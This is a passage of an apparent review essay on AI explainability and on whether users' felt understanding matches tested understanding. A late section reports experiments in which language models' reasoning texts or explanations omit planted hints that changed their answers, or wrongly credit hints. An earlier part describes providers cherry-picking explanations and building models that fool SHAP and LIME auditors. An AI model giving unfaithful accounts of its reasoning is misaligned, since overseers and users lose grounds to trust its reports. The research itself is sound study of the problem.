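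There are ways around the result. For a linear model, all the methods Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover the right answer. Anyone who can run the model can also test changed inputs instead of relying on the scores. In one example with ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms, assuming the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

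Retraining a model can also change its explanations. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider features that overlap, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Two training runs on the same data can produce almost equally good models that rank these features in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same across runs must then be wrong about one of the models, unless it declares the features tied. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. A chart that puts income first may therefore be faithful to the lender's current model and still reflect chance in its training.

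### Why disagreement leaves room for choice

Explanation methods can disagree even about a single output of one model. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often ran into such disagreements. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top eleven words. However, SHAP and LIME, another popular method, agreed closely on which regions of an image mattered.

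Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of explanations of the same output and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In about a third of the answers, participants cited the method's theory or publication date, and in about a third they cited which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, only two suggested resolving them with measures such as faithfulness, and those measures can also conflict.

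*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. When a team debugs its own model, conflicting explanations are a nuisance, but nobody gains from picking the wrong one. A bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may contest it is in an adversarial setting. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings and the reference data, and has some freedom in choosing the model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain a shared prediction quite differently for each. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP charts of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

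Bordt and colleagues argue that no fact determines which of several reasonable explanations is correct, so the customer has no grounds for objecting to the bank's choice. An examiner can only check an explanation by querying the model, and might as well test the model's decisions directly. This is good advice for examiners, but the claim that no explanation is correct is too broad. A *counterfactual explanation*, which states how the input would have to differ for the output to change, is either true or false of the model. An example is "you would have got the loan if you had earned $10,000 more".

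Many explanations of the same decision can be true, so whoever provides one can choose among them. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a credit dataset. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a rejected loan applicant. The lender tells her that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. This is true, but the lender leaves out that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Hinns and colleagues count this as cherry-picking because the lender claims to prefer explanations that change fewer features, but withheld one that changes only her gender.

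Even an auditor with the lender's code can miss deception about how explanations are chosen. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who claimed to prefer explanations with few changes but secretly avoided any that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked the first ten cases would have found nothing wrong. Eight of the first hundred explanations were worse by the provider's stated criterion than an available alternative. The deception was easier to detect when the provider claimed to prefer the smallest overall change, because fewer explanations tied on that criterion.

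A provider can also build a model to mislead the explanation method. The explanation methods SHAP and LIME feed a model altered inputs, many of them unlike any real applicant. If the model treats these inputs fairly but discriminates against real applicants, its explanations look fair. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that post-hoc explanations can make an unfair model look fair if the auditor relies on them, even when the public can see the model's predictions.

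Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This might produce simpler models that every method describes well. But agreement that developers have trained for is weaker evidence of faithfulness than agreement that arises without such training.

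### Is the feeling of understanding evidence of understanding?

A reader who cannot check an explanation may fall back on the feeling that it makes sense. Philosophers of science disagree about how far to trust this feeling. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that it is highly unreliable because people are generally overconfident. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, also considers it unreliable but objects to Trout's argument. Trout cited no studies of how people judge explanations, and some psychologists doubt that people have a general bias towards overconfidence. Ylikoski relies instead on Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, which seemed to reveal a specific illusion about explanations. The distinction between general overconfidence and a specific illusion is less clear today, since Meyers and colleagues found that failing to explain one thing also lowers people's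 confidence about other things.

Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability, chiefly the ability to infer correctly what would happen if things were different, and the feeling of understanding as only a fallible sign of that ability. An applicant who finds the SHAP chart clear but cannot predict how a raise would change the model's output does not understand the model in that respect. Ylikoski suggests that scientists sometimes mistake their grasp of a theory for a grasp of what the theory is about. Readers of AI explanations could similarly mistake understanding a chart for understanding the model.

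Ylikoski also describes an "explanation effect", in which people think an event more probable once they have a story that explains it. By Bayes' rule, a story should raise the probability only if true claims are more likely than false ones to come with one.

Defenders of the feeling of understanding give it a more modest role. In work that Ylikoski describes, Keil suggests that the feeling signals when someone knows enough to stop looking for more information, which is useful because nobody has time to understand everything. It also gives people confidence to try things. Other writers add that satisfying curiosity is rewarding and so motivates people to learn. The feeling can have these benefits without being right every time. Ylikoski accepts them and, unlike Trout, would keep the notion of understanding.

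The defenders' case is strongest where people discover their mistakes. People who wrongly feel they understand a bicycle find out when they try to repair one. A reader of an AI explanation may never find out, and if developers have selected explanations that people approve of, the explanation may produce a feeling of understanding even in readers who have not understood it. The stopping signal then does harm, because readers stop checking when they feel most satisfied. Ylikoski doubts that people could easily learn to make the feeling more accurate, since research on reading shows that people struggle to judge their own comprehension.

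### When the reader can check each step

The main exception is an explanation that also argues for the answer in steps the reader can check. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 misdescribed what happened inside the model, but its arithmetic is sound. Six plus nine is 15, which gives 5 and carries 1, and three plus five plus one is 9. A reader who follows these steps knows that 95 is right without trusting the model.

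Checking helps by reducing the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts. If only 5% of wrong answers in the earlier example had an explanation that passed the check, instead of 30%, the probability of a right answer would rise from 92% to almost 99%. Selection for approval would also do less damage, because better wording cannot make a false sum true, though it might make the error harder to find.

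Computer code is a similar case. Sarkar gives the example of an AI system that writes spreadsheet formulas. Its users need to know what a formula does more than how the model came up with it. They can test what it does, but only on the inputs they try.

Formal proofs allow the strictest checking, because a program can verify every step. Caraker and colleagues translated their theorems into Lean, a language for such proofs, and found two logical inconsistencies that informal review had missed. But Lean confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, and people still have to judge whether those assumptions fit real models. Most explanations of loan decisions or diagnoses don't allow checking nearly this strict. A loan officer can check that an applicant missed two payments, but not that this made the applicant too likely to default.

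A reader can check the whole argument and still not know how the model arrived at the answer. Researchers have to experiment on the model to find out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Inside the model, they found a representation of Texas that seemed to lead to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with a representation of California, the model answered Sacramento, as expected if the Texas representation had led to the original answer. Such experiments take a lot of work for each question and require access to the model's internals.

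Natural language autoencoders, a newer tool, produce explanations of this kind with much less work. One network describes a model's internal state in English, and a second tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Developers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close to the original as possible. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a state while being wrong about what the state does, much as a postcode identifies a street without describing it. Anthropic, which introduced the tool, checks the tool's findings with other methods before fully trusting them.

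## Experiments comparing felt understanding with tested understanding

People who cannot check an explanation may still feel that they understand the model. To test whether they do understand it, researchers have participants look at a model's outputs and explanations, rate how well they understand the model, and take a test, usually forward simulation. In most of these experiments, the ratings predict the test scores poorly.

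### Early prediction studies

Researchers used prediction tests to evaluate AI explanations before anyone tested readers for an illusion of explanatory depth. Hase and Bansal (2020) asked people to predict models' outputs on text and tabular data, and found that only some kinds of explanation helped. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found that neither people's ratings nor their success at predicting an AI's output reliably showed how well they would make decisions with its help.

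Sometimes tested understanding improves and felt understanding does not. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues of a university admissions algorithm. People who could see the algorithm's inner workings did better on the test but did not feel they understood it better, possibly because there was too much to take in.

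Later studies compared explanation methods. According to Baer and colleagues, Colin and colleagues (2022) showed people heatmaps over images along with an AI's outputs, then had them predict its output for new images. Methods with higher computed faithfulness scores did not clearly lead to better predictions, and on some sets of images higher scores were associated with worse predictions. Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods using people's ratings, their performance on tasks and computed scores. The best method depended on which measure was used. But the methods in these studies also produced heatmaps that differed in how detailed and complex they looked, so it is hard to say what caused any difference between the methods.

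### Ratings before and after a test

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's protocol to AI explanations. To their knowledge, nobody had systematically tested for the illusion of explanatory depth in that setting before.

Participants played private lenders on a lending website. A model made of 100 decision trees estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a table, with SHAP scores shown as coloured shading. Red marked values that raised the estimate above the average of 32%, blue marked values that lowered it, and stronger colours meant larger effects. Participants could also load new requests, or make up a borrower and see what the model would estimate. This gave them more ways to examine the model than an applicant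 or loan officer has with a single chart.

The rating scale ran from 1 to 7, and participants learned what the levels meant before using it. Level 1 meant they could name the features the model used and what it predicted. Level 4 meant they understood which features mattered more than others. Level 7 meant they understood how much each value of each feature mattered and how the features interacted.

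Forty people recruited through a university took part under supervision by video call, and 107 crowd workers, all with degrees, took part online without supervision. The crowd workers first spent five minutes looking at the model's estimates without explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, described in 50 to 100 words how the model behaved, answered eight prediction questions, and saw their results. They rated their understanding after each stage.

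| When participants rated their understanding | Supervised group (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing estimates without explanations | no such stage | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing how the model behaves | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The crowd workers' average rating of their own understanding rose by 0.42 points when they got explanations, then fell by a full point when they saw their results, leaving it lower than before they had seen any explanation. On average they had answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, while guessing would have averaged 1.86.

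The supervised group did little better on the test, with 2.85 correct answers, but its ratings had already fallen before the test, when people wrote down how the model worked. At that stage, 48% of the supervised participants lowered their rating by at least a point, compared with 25% of the crowd workers. Chromik and colleagues think this was because the supervised participants put in more effort. They spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations and 10.9 minutes writing, while crowd workers spent 3.8 and 6.7. If that is right, asking people to explain a model makes them more realistic about their understanding only when they try hard enough to notice what they can't explain. But the two groups also came from different places, so effort may not explain the whole difference.

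Answering the prediction questions did not lower the average rating in either group. People got most of the questions wrong without noticing, and revised their opinion only after they saw the correct answers. Crowd workers tended to lower their ratings even when they got five of the eight questions right, so they had probably expected to do better.

Six supervised participants thought aloud as they worked. They could read the explanation of a single loan but had trouble telling which patterns held for loans in general. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Some assumed that a feature always changed the risk in the same direction, as if each extra dependent would have the same kind of effect, and called the model illogical when they found exceptions.

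One weakness of the experiment as a test of the illusion is that it had no group that only repeated the ratings. In the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, repeating the ratings was enough to lower them by 0.15 to 0.19 points. The crowd workers' final drop was about five times as large, so repetition is unlikely to explain it, but it could explain their small drop after writing.

The test also required more knowledge than most participants claimed to have. Someone at level 4 claims to know which features matter more than others. But six of the eight questions required participants to place the model's estimate in the right fifth of the scale from 0% to 100%, which takes knowledge closer to level 7. A person could honestly rate themselves 4 and still get most of these questions wrong. The drop in self-ratings after participants saw their results is better evidence of overconfidence than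 the low scores, because participants themselves decided they had claimed too much.

Finally, every participant saw the explanations before taking the test. They may have scored better than chance because they learned something about the model from SHAP, or because they already knew that people with a bad credit history are more likely to default, so it is unclear whether the rise from 4.33 to 4.75 was justified.

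### What happens as explanations get less faithful

Baer and colleagues designed their experiment so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. Each curve was a randomly wandering line of 200 points, with a peak or a valley added somewhere along a stretch of 30 points. The simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The random part of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to know where to look. The heatmap didn't show the class, so they also had to look at the curve underneath and work out the rule.

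In the fully correct condition, the highlighted stretch matched the one that decided the class. In the other conditions, the researchers moved the highlight sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the deciding stretch. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. Participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 practice curves, seeing the answer after each, and then for 20 test curves without answers. Guessing would get half of the predictions right. Afterwards, participants described the rule they thought the AI followed.

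| Correctness of the heatmaps | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Before collecting data, the researchers chose ten percentage points, or two extra errors in 20, as the difference they wanted to be able to rule out. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and clearly lower at 70% than at 85%. They found no drop in accuracy from 70% to 55% correctness and could rule out a ten-point drop. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85% than at 100%, but this comparison was inconclusive because the data were consistent with anything from a 14.8-point drop to a 1.7-point gain.

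Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which explanations stop being useful. A steady decline would fit about as well, because accuracy fell by similar amounts in the two steps from 100% to 70%, and at 70% it was already so close to chance that it could hardly fall further.

Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI. Some participants may have failed because they looked only at the colours. Across the four conditions, 23 people described only the highlighted areas, not the curve, when asked for the rule.

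### When ratings track accuracy

Of the people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. That share was 40% among people whose heatmaps were 70% correct and 37% among those whose heatmaps were 55% correct. The share who felt they understood fell by about a third, while participants' accuracy fell from 19 points above guessing to less than five. The people in the two lowest groups had also been wrong on about half of the practice curves and had seen the right answer each time. Chromik's crowd workers lowered their ratings sharply after seeing a total score. People may overlook a series of individual results more easily than a total.

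The 59% figure is a little higher than the 45% of participants (23 of 51) who had learned to predict well, but this comparison doesn't show whether the people who felt they understood were the ones who did. Participants rated five statements, adapted from a common questionnaire called the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, about such things as their understanding and how complete the explanations seemed. The ratings correlated strongly with one another, at .65 to .83 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Averaged over the four conditions, none correlated with accuracy at more than .24.

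When the heatmaps were fully correct, the correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from .28 to .43. At the other levels of correctness, most were close to zero. Baer and colleagues conclude that ratings tracked accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and even then mainly among people who predicted well.

At the two lowest levels, people's ratings were almost bound not to track how well they predicted, because most of the differences between their scores were luck. Guessing on all 20 curves would give a standard deviation of about .11, and the actual figures were .131 and .125. The group at 85% is more informative. Its standard deviation of .179 means that some people did predict better than others, and their ratings mostly failed to reflect this. But a correlation in a group of 51 can easily be off by .2, so the contrast between 85% and 100% needs repeating before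 anyone relies on it.

If this result holds up, asking readers whether they understood an explanation is an unreliable way to evaluate it. Their ratings would be informative only when the explanations are already faithful, and a researcher who knew the explanations were faithful would have less need of the ratings.

### Answers people made up

Readers can also understand everything in an explanation and still draw conclusions that it does not support. Xuan and colleagues tested for this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The explanations were of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body-mass index (BMI). The models were simple enough for the researchers to know that every explanation was faithful, so inaccurate explanations could not have caused any wrong conclusions.

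Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. Each explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, a bar chart showed how much a model relied on each measurement overall. That was enough to identify the most important measurement, but not to tell whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk.

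When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants were right 85% of the time with a map of how predictions change with two measurements, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with a counterfactual explanation and 50% with a description of the whole model. When it didn't give enough information, they did best with the counterfactual explanation, but even then only 39% recognized that they could not tell whether the statement was true. Many people thought the two measurements on the map must be the most important, although the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used. People who did well on the statements they could judge from the explanation did no better than others on the rest.

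For the bar chart and the description of the whole model, people who misjudged the open statement were also more confident than those who got it right. This may be overconfidence, as Xuan and colleagues believe, but people who answer "cannot infer" may report low confidence just because the answer feels like an admission of ignorance. Some of the mistakes are also understandable, because many people know that a high BMI goes with diabetes and would expect a working model to have learned this. They were probably right about the model, but they were mistaken in thinking the chart showed it.

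Xuan and colleagues also argue that explanations mislead more when they are easier to understand. People found the map and the bar chart easier than the other two explanations, but only the counterfactual explanation led to reliably better answers on the open statements. Participants found the description of the whole model hardest to understand, but over-read it about as often as the easy ones.

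*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning to find out where the unsupported answers come from. They saw three explanations of why a model gave Alex, who wanted a higher credit card limit, a score of 31. These were a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of curves showing how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. The interviewers asked the same four questions about each explanation, and asked people how they had reached their answers. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

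People usually read the information correctly when it was there. When it was missing, they rarely said so, and instead made an assumption about how the explanation worked and based their answer on that assumption.

| Explanation | Question it could not answer | Assumption people made | How many of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | Would a higher value of this feature raise the score? | The sign and size of a feature's contribution show what changing it would do | 4 |
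| Counterfactual explanation | Which features mattered most? | The ones in the smallest sufficient change | 7 |
| Curves | Which features mattered most? | The ones whose curves are steepest or have the most striking shape | 9 |
| Curves | Would the same pattern hold for other applicants? | Yes, because the model treats everyone alike | 9 |

One interviewee reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be too low and Alex should raise them. This guess is sensible and would be right for many models, but it is wrong for model B in the earlier loan example, where income had a positive SHAP score and raising it still hurt the applicant. SHAP scores can also mislead people about steepness, since a feature with a steep curve can have a score of zero, as income did for one applicant under model A.

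Showing all three explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes, even though together they contained every answer. People tended to settle on a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One participant had ranked the features by the steepness of the curves, found that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and concluded that the curves were a valid way to rank features. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate chart also left many of the original misreadings uncorrected because it never explained what was wrong with them.

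An interview question can make people feel they have to give an answer. The researchers therefore ran an online test with 316 people that always offered "cannot tell from this explanation" as an answer. People who saw a SHAP chart without further help answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly but recognized only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. People who saw the curves recognized 16.4%.

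Other participants first practised with a chatbot that pointed out when their question went beyond the explanation and why. They then took the test without it and recognized 49.7% of the unanswerable questions for SHAP and 34.3% for the curves. When the chatbot also supplied an explanation that did answer the question, the figures rose to 65.7% and 60.6%. These participants also improved on the answerable questions, which suggests they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, since that would have lowered their scores on those questions.

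Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand hardly changed. People who used the full chatbot recognized the limits of the SHAP chart more than twice as often as people without help, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

### Ratings without a test

Many studies still collect only ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), for example, a language model wrote captions for the charts and heatmaps that other explanation methods produce. In seven scenarios, such as credit risk and defects in circuit boards, 128 people saw each picture once with a caption and once without. Each time, they used a five-point scale to rate their understanding of how the model being explained works and their trust in its prediction.

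With captions, average felt understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Felt understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and it rose again in a separate sample of 63 people who read captions by an older language model. The captions made people feel they understood better, but Truss and colleagues did not test whether they did. There are at least three possible reasons for the change.

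People may have learned something from the captions, which explained the colours. The circuit-board caption also included a warning that the heatmap showed where the model had found an anomaly, not why the anomaly occurred. Similar information helped people in the chatbot experiment. The captions also added text, and people in the neuroscience experiments found longer explanations more satisfying whatever they contained. Some of the text was closer to a recommendation. The circuit-board caption cited an earlier study in which heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system but doesn't explain how the model works.

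People spent about 5% longer on pages with a caption, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, even though each caption had six parts. They may have skimmed the captions, or they may have read them and spent less time puzzling over the picture, but the page times alone can't show which.

Truss and colleagues also found that the rise in felt understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. They see this as evidence that people trusted the predictions more because they felt they understood the model. But people who like a page may simply rate it higher on every question. In the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues, the five ratings agreed closely with one another and were only weakly related to accuracy. If the captions improved only felt understanding, people trusted the predictions more without having better reason to.

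A few prediction questions after each picture would have helped distinguish these possibilities. The size of the change in ratings cannot distinguish them, because Chromik's crowd workers also rated their understanding higher after seeing explanations, then lowered their ratings again before the session ended.

### Is prediction the right test?

Prediction tests differ in what they require. In Chromik's test, participants saw a new borrower's details and had to predict the model's estimate from what they remembered of its behavior. They could not see a SHAP chart during the test, because its scores add up to the model's estimate and would have revealed the answer. In the experiment with curves, the heatmap stayed on the screen. Someone could therefore pass one test and fail the other, since the first measured what people had learned about the model and the second measured whether they could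 use an explanation of the case they were judging.

A person can also predict well without knowing why the predictions work. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one, such as the curve's overall trend, and 2 said they had found no pattern or described only the heatmap. Those who didn't name the right rule may have learned to associate certain shapes with certain classes without being able to say so. Naming the right rule but predicting poorly was more common at 85% correctness, where 17 people named the rule but only 8 of them predicted at least 16 curves correctly. Short written answers are hard to classify, and a passing mention of peaks was enough to count as right. Even so, asking people for an explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil did, would often give different results about who understands than asking them for predictions.

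When a model is complicated, failing to predict its output is weak evidence of misunderstanding. Chromik and colleagues doubt that people will ever correctly predict the behaviour of complex models. A loan officer may know that a model gives too much weight to missed payments, and rightly overrule it for that reason, but be unable to say whether its estimate will be 55% or 65%. Prediction tests are therefore better for comparing how much two explanations teach people than for judging whether someone understands enough for their job.

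*Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes a test that does not rely on prediction. Participants see three image classifiers that give the same answers for five pictures but different explanations, and choose the one they think will be most accurate on new pictures. Since the answers are identical, participants can use only the explanations to choose. But the researchers deliberately picked pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable-looking explanations, so participants could pass by judging plausibility alone. The test does not measure whether they can tell when a sensible-looking explanation comes from a bad classifier.

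Most participants in these experiments were also lay people with little time. The experiment with curves took a typical participant 12 minutes, and the experiment on open statements took about 13. In the latter, participants with more education did better both on statements that the explanation settled and on those it left open, while participants with a technical background did better only on the settled ones. One of Chromik's supervised participants said that a second round would have helped them understand the model much better, but the study had only one. A loan officer who uses the same model for months gets many more rounds, though usually without a prediction test or a score afterward.

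## Experiments on language models' accounts of their own answers

People often misread SHAP charts because they have to work out what the scores mean. A language model's own explanation avoids this difficulty because it is in ordinary prose. But the text may leave out what caused the answer, and readers may misjudge how the model used the factors it mentions. Researchers have tested for both problems, though in many of their experiments the reader is another language model instead of a person.

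### Planted hints

Researchers can show that a model's account of its answer leaves out a cause only if they already know the cause, so they plant one. They ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint changed its answer. The researchers then check whether the account mentions the hint. An account that gives only reasons about the subject is unfaithful, even if those reasons are sensible.

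*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models that wrote out their steps before answering would mention hints that influenced their answers. Hints toward wrong answers cut the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the test on models trained to write reasoning text. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

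*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen models, which answered without reasoning text and then had to explain their answers. Each prompt contained a hint, either a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute or a cue attached to an exam question. For each kind of hint and each model, the researchers collected 150 cases in which the hint had changed the answer and 150 in which the model would have given the same answer without it. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, also read the larger Qwen model's answers and explained them. The table shows how often each model's explanations attributed the answer to the hint.

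| Who explained the answer | Opinion that changed the answer | Opinion that made no difference | Exam cue that changed the answer | Exam cue that made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

The cases in which the hint made no difference show whether a model attributes its answers to the hint indiscriminately. Opus attributed its answer to the user's opinion every time, so it would have looked perfectly honest if the researchers had counted only the cases in which the opinion mattered. Across all cases it was right half the time, the same as guessing. Training the larger Qwen model on the results of experiments on its own behavior had a similar side effect. The model correctly attributed its answer to the hint more often, in 61% of the opinion cases and 70%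 of the exam cases, but it also wrongly did so in about 30% of the cases in which the hint made no difference.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted hints are becoming less useful as a test because newer models seldom follow them. Karvonen and colleagues ran into this problem with the larger Qwen model, which so rarely gave a consistently wrong answer to an exam question that they had to plant hints toward random options, including the correct one. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even when a model ignores hints, its accounts may still leave out other causes of its answers, which this test would not detect.

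In these tests, the reader only checks whether the account mentions the hint. The tests therefore don't measure what ordinary readers would conclude.

### Causes that nobody planted

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) looks for omissions without planting anything. The method changes the concepts in a question, finds which ones most affect the model's answer, and compares them with the concepts the explanation mentions. Mayne and colleagues object that changing one concept at a time misses combinations that matter, as in the lender's model that approved only applicants with both an income and a clean record. They also applied the method to breast cancer records and found that it produced medically inconsistent patients.

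Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search real conversations for odd behavior, edit the prompts, and collect up to 30 new responses to each edited prompt. In one case, a user had asked for a short story about two shows from a list of 14. Qwen3-8B, this time writing reasoning text, chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and cited the show's popularity in that text. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Popularity is a good reason to choose a show, so a reader would have had no cause to suspect that its position on the list mattered. The researchers give this as an example and do not estimate how often such omissions occur.

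### Can people tell which sentences mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people reading a model's reasoning text can tell how the model used it. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 grade-school maths problems and split each reasoning text into sentences. The researchers then chose a target sentence, deleted only one earlier sentence, and had the model generate the target sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, they counted the target as depending on the deleted sentence.

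The model always chose its most probable next word, so random sampling could not affect the result. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. Levy and colleagues counted scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and excluded scores in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw a maths problem and the reasoning text up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. The target depended on exactly one of the four, and participants had to say which. As a clue, they saw how the target sentence would begin if the sentence it depended on were missing. The best performers earned a bonus.

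Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant got 48% and the worst 12%. People who took longer over a question did no better on it, and neither a science background nor familiarity with reasoning text helped. Accuracy differed by which model had written the text. It was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing.

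Agreement among readers was not a reliable guide either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. That choice was right on 10 of the 25 (40%), and guessing would have been right on about six. The paper's abstract gives 42%, but its results section gives 40%.

### Is deleting a sentence a fair measure?

In one of the paper's examples, a maths problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally point to the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the sentence with the length made no difference, presumably because the problem also gave the length.

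Deletion thus shows which sentences the model needed, and these may not be the ones it used. If a fact appears twice, deleting either copy may change nothing even though the model uses both. The method also cannot test the sentence immediately before the target, often the one a reader would name first, because the model would write it again.

The measure also counts changes that have little to do with solving the problem. In a question about the price of 16 glasses, the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?", depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model stated the total instead. The effect is real and surprising, but someone who missed it has not misunderstood how the model worked out the price. Levy and colleagues measured changes in the next sentence, not in the final answer.

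Some of the effects may also be small. The model always picked the most probable word, so a deletion that barely shifted the probabilities could change which sentence it wrote. Collecting many responses to each deletion, as Karvonen and colleagues did for their edited prompts, would distinguish strong effects from near ties.

In the study's defence, the instructions explained exactly what the test was, so participants did not have to guess what "depend" meant. In a problem about sheep, the most popular choice was a sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. That fact reappeared just before the target sentence, so a careful reader could have ruled out the first mention. But the correct answer, "Seattle has 20 sheep," also repeated something the text had already said, so looking for repetition would not have been enough to find it.

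The experiment is good evidence that people cannot tell from a model's reasoning text how the model would respond if part of the text were missing. This matters to auditors who want to know what influences the model's answers. The experiment is weaker evidence that people misunderstand the solution in the text, and it did not test whether reasoning text helps people catch wrong answers.

### Rating explanations one at a time

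People may find it easier to judge explanations when they can compare them. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked people how much they trusted a language model's replies, some of which came with misleading explanations, in settings such as a reporter choosing a headline. People seemed able to identify the misleading explanations when they compared replies. But when they rated each reply separately on a scale, they rated those with unfaithful explanations as equally trustworthy, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) describe the result in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

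Ordinary users usually see one reply at a time, so the single ratings are closer to real use. But they are less sensitive, because each person uses a scale differently, and this could hide a small difference in trust. Sharma and colleagues also did not establish how faithful the model's genuine explanations were. If those were partly unfaithful too, the difference people had to detect was smaller than the labels suggest.

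### Predicting the answer to a related question

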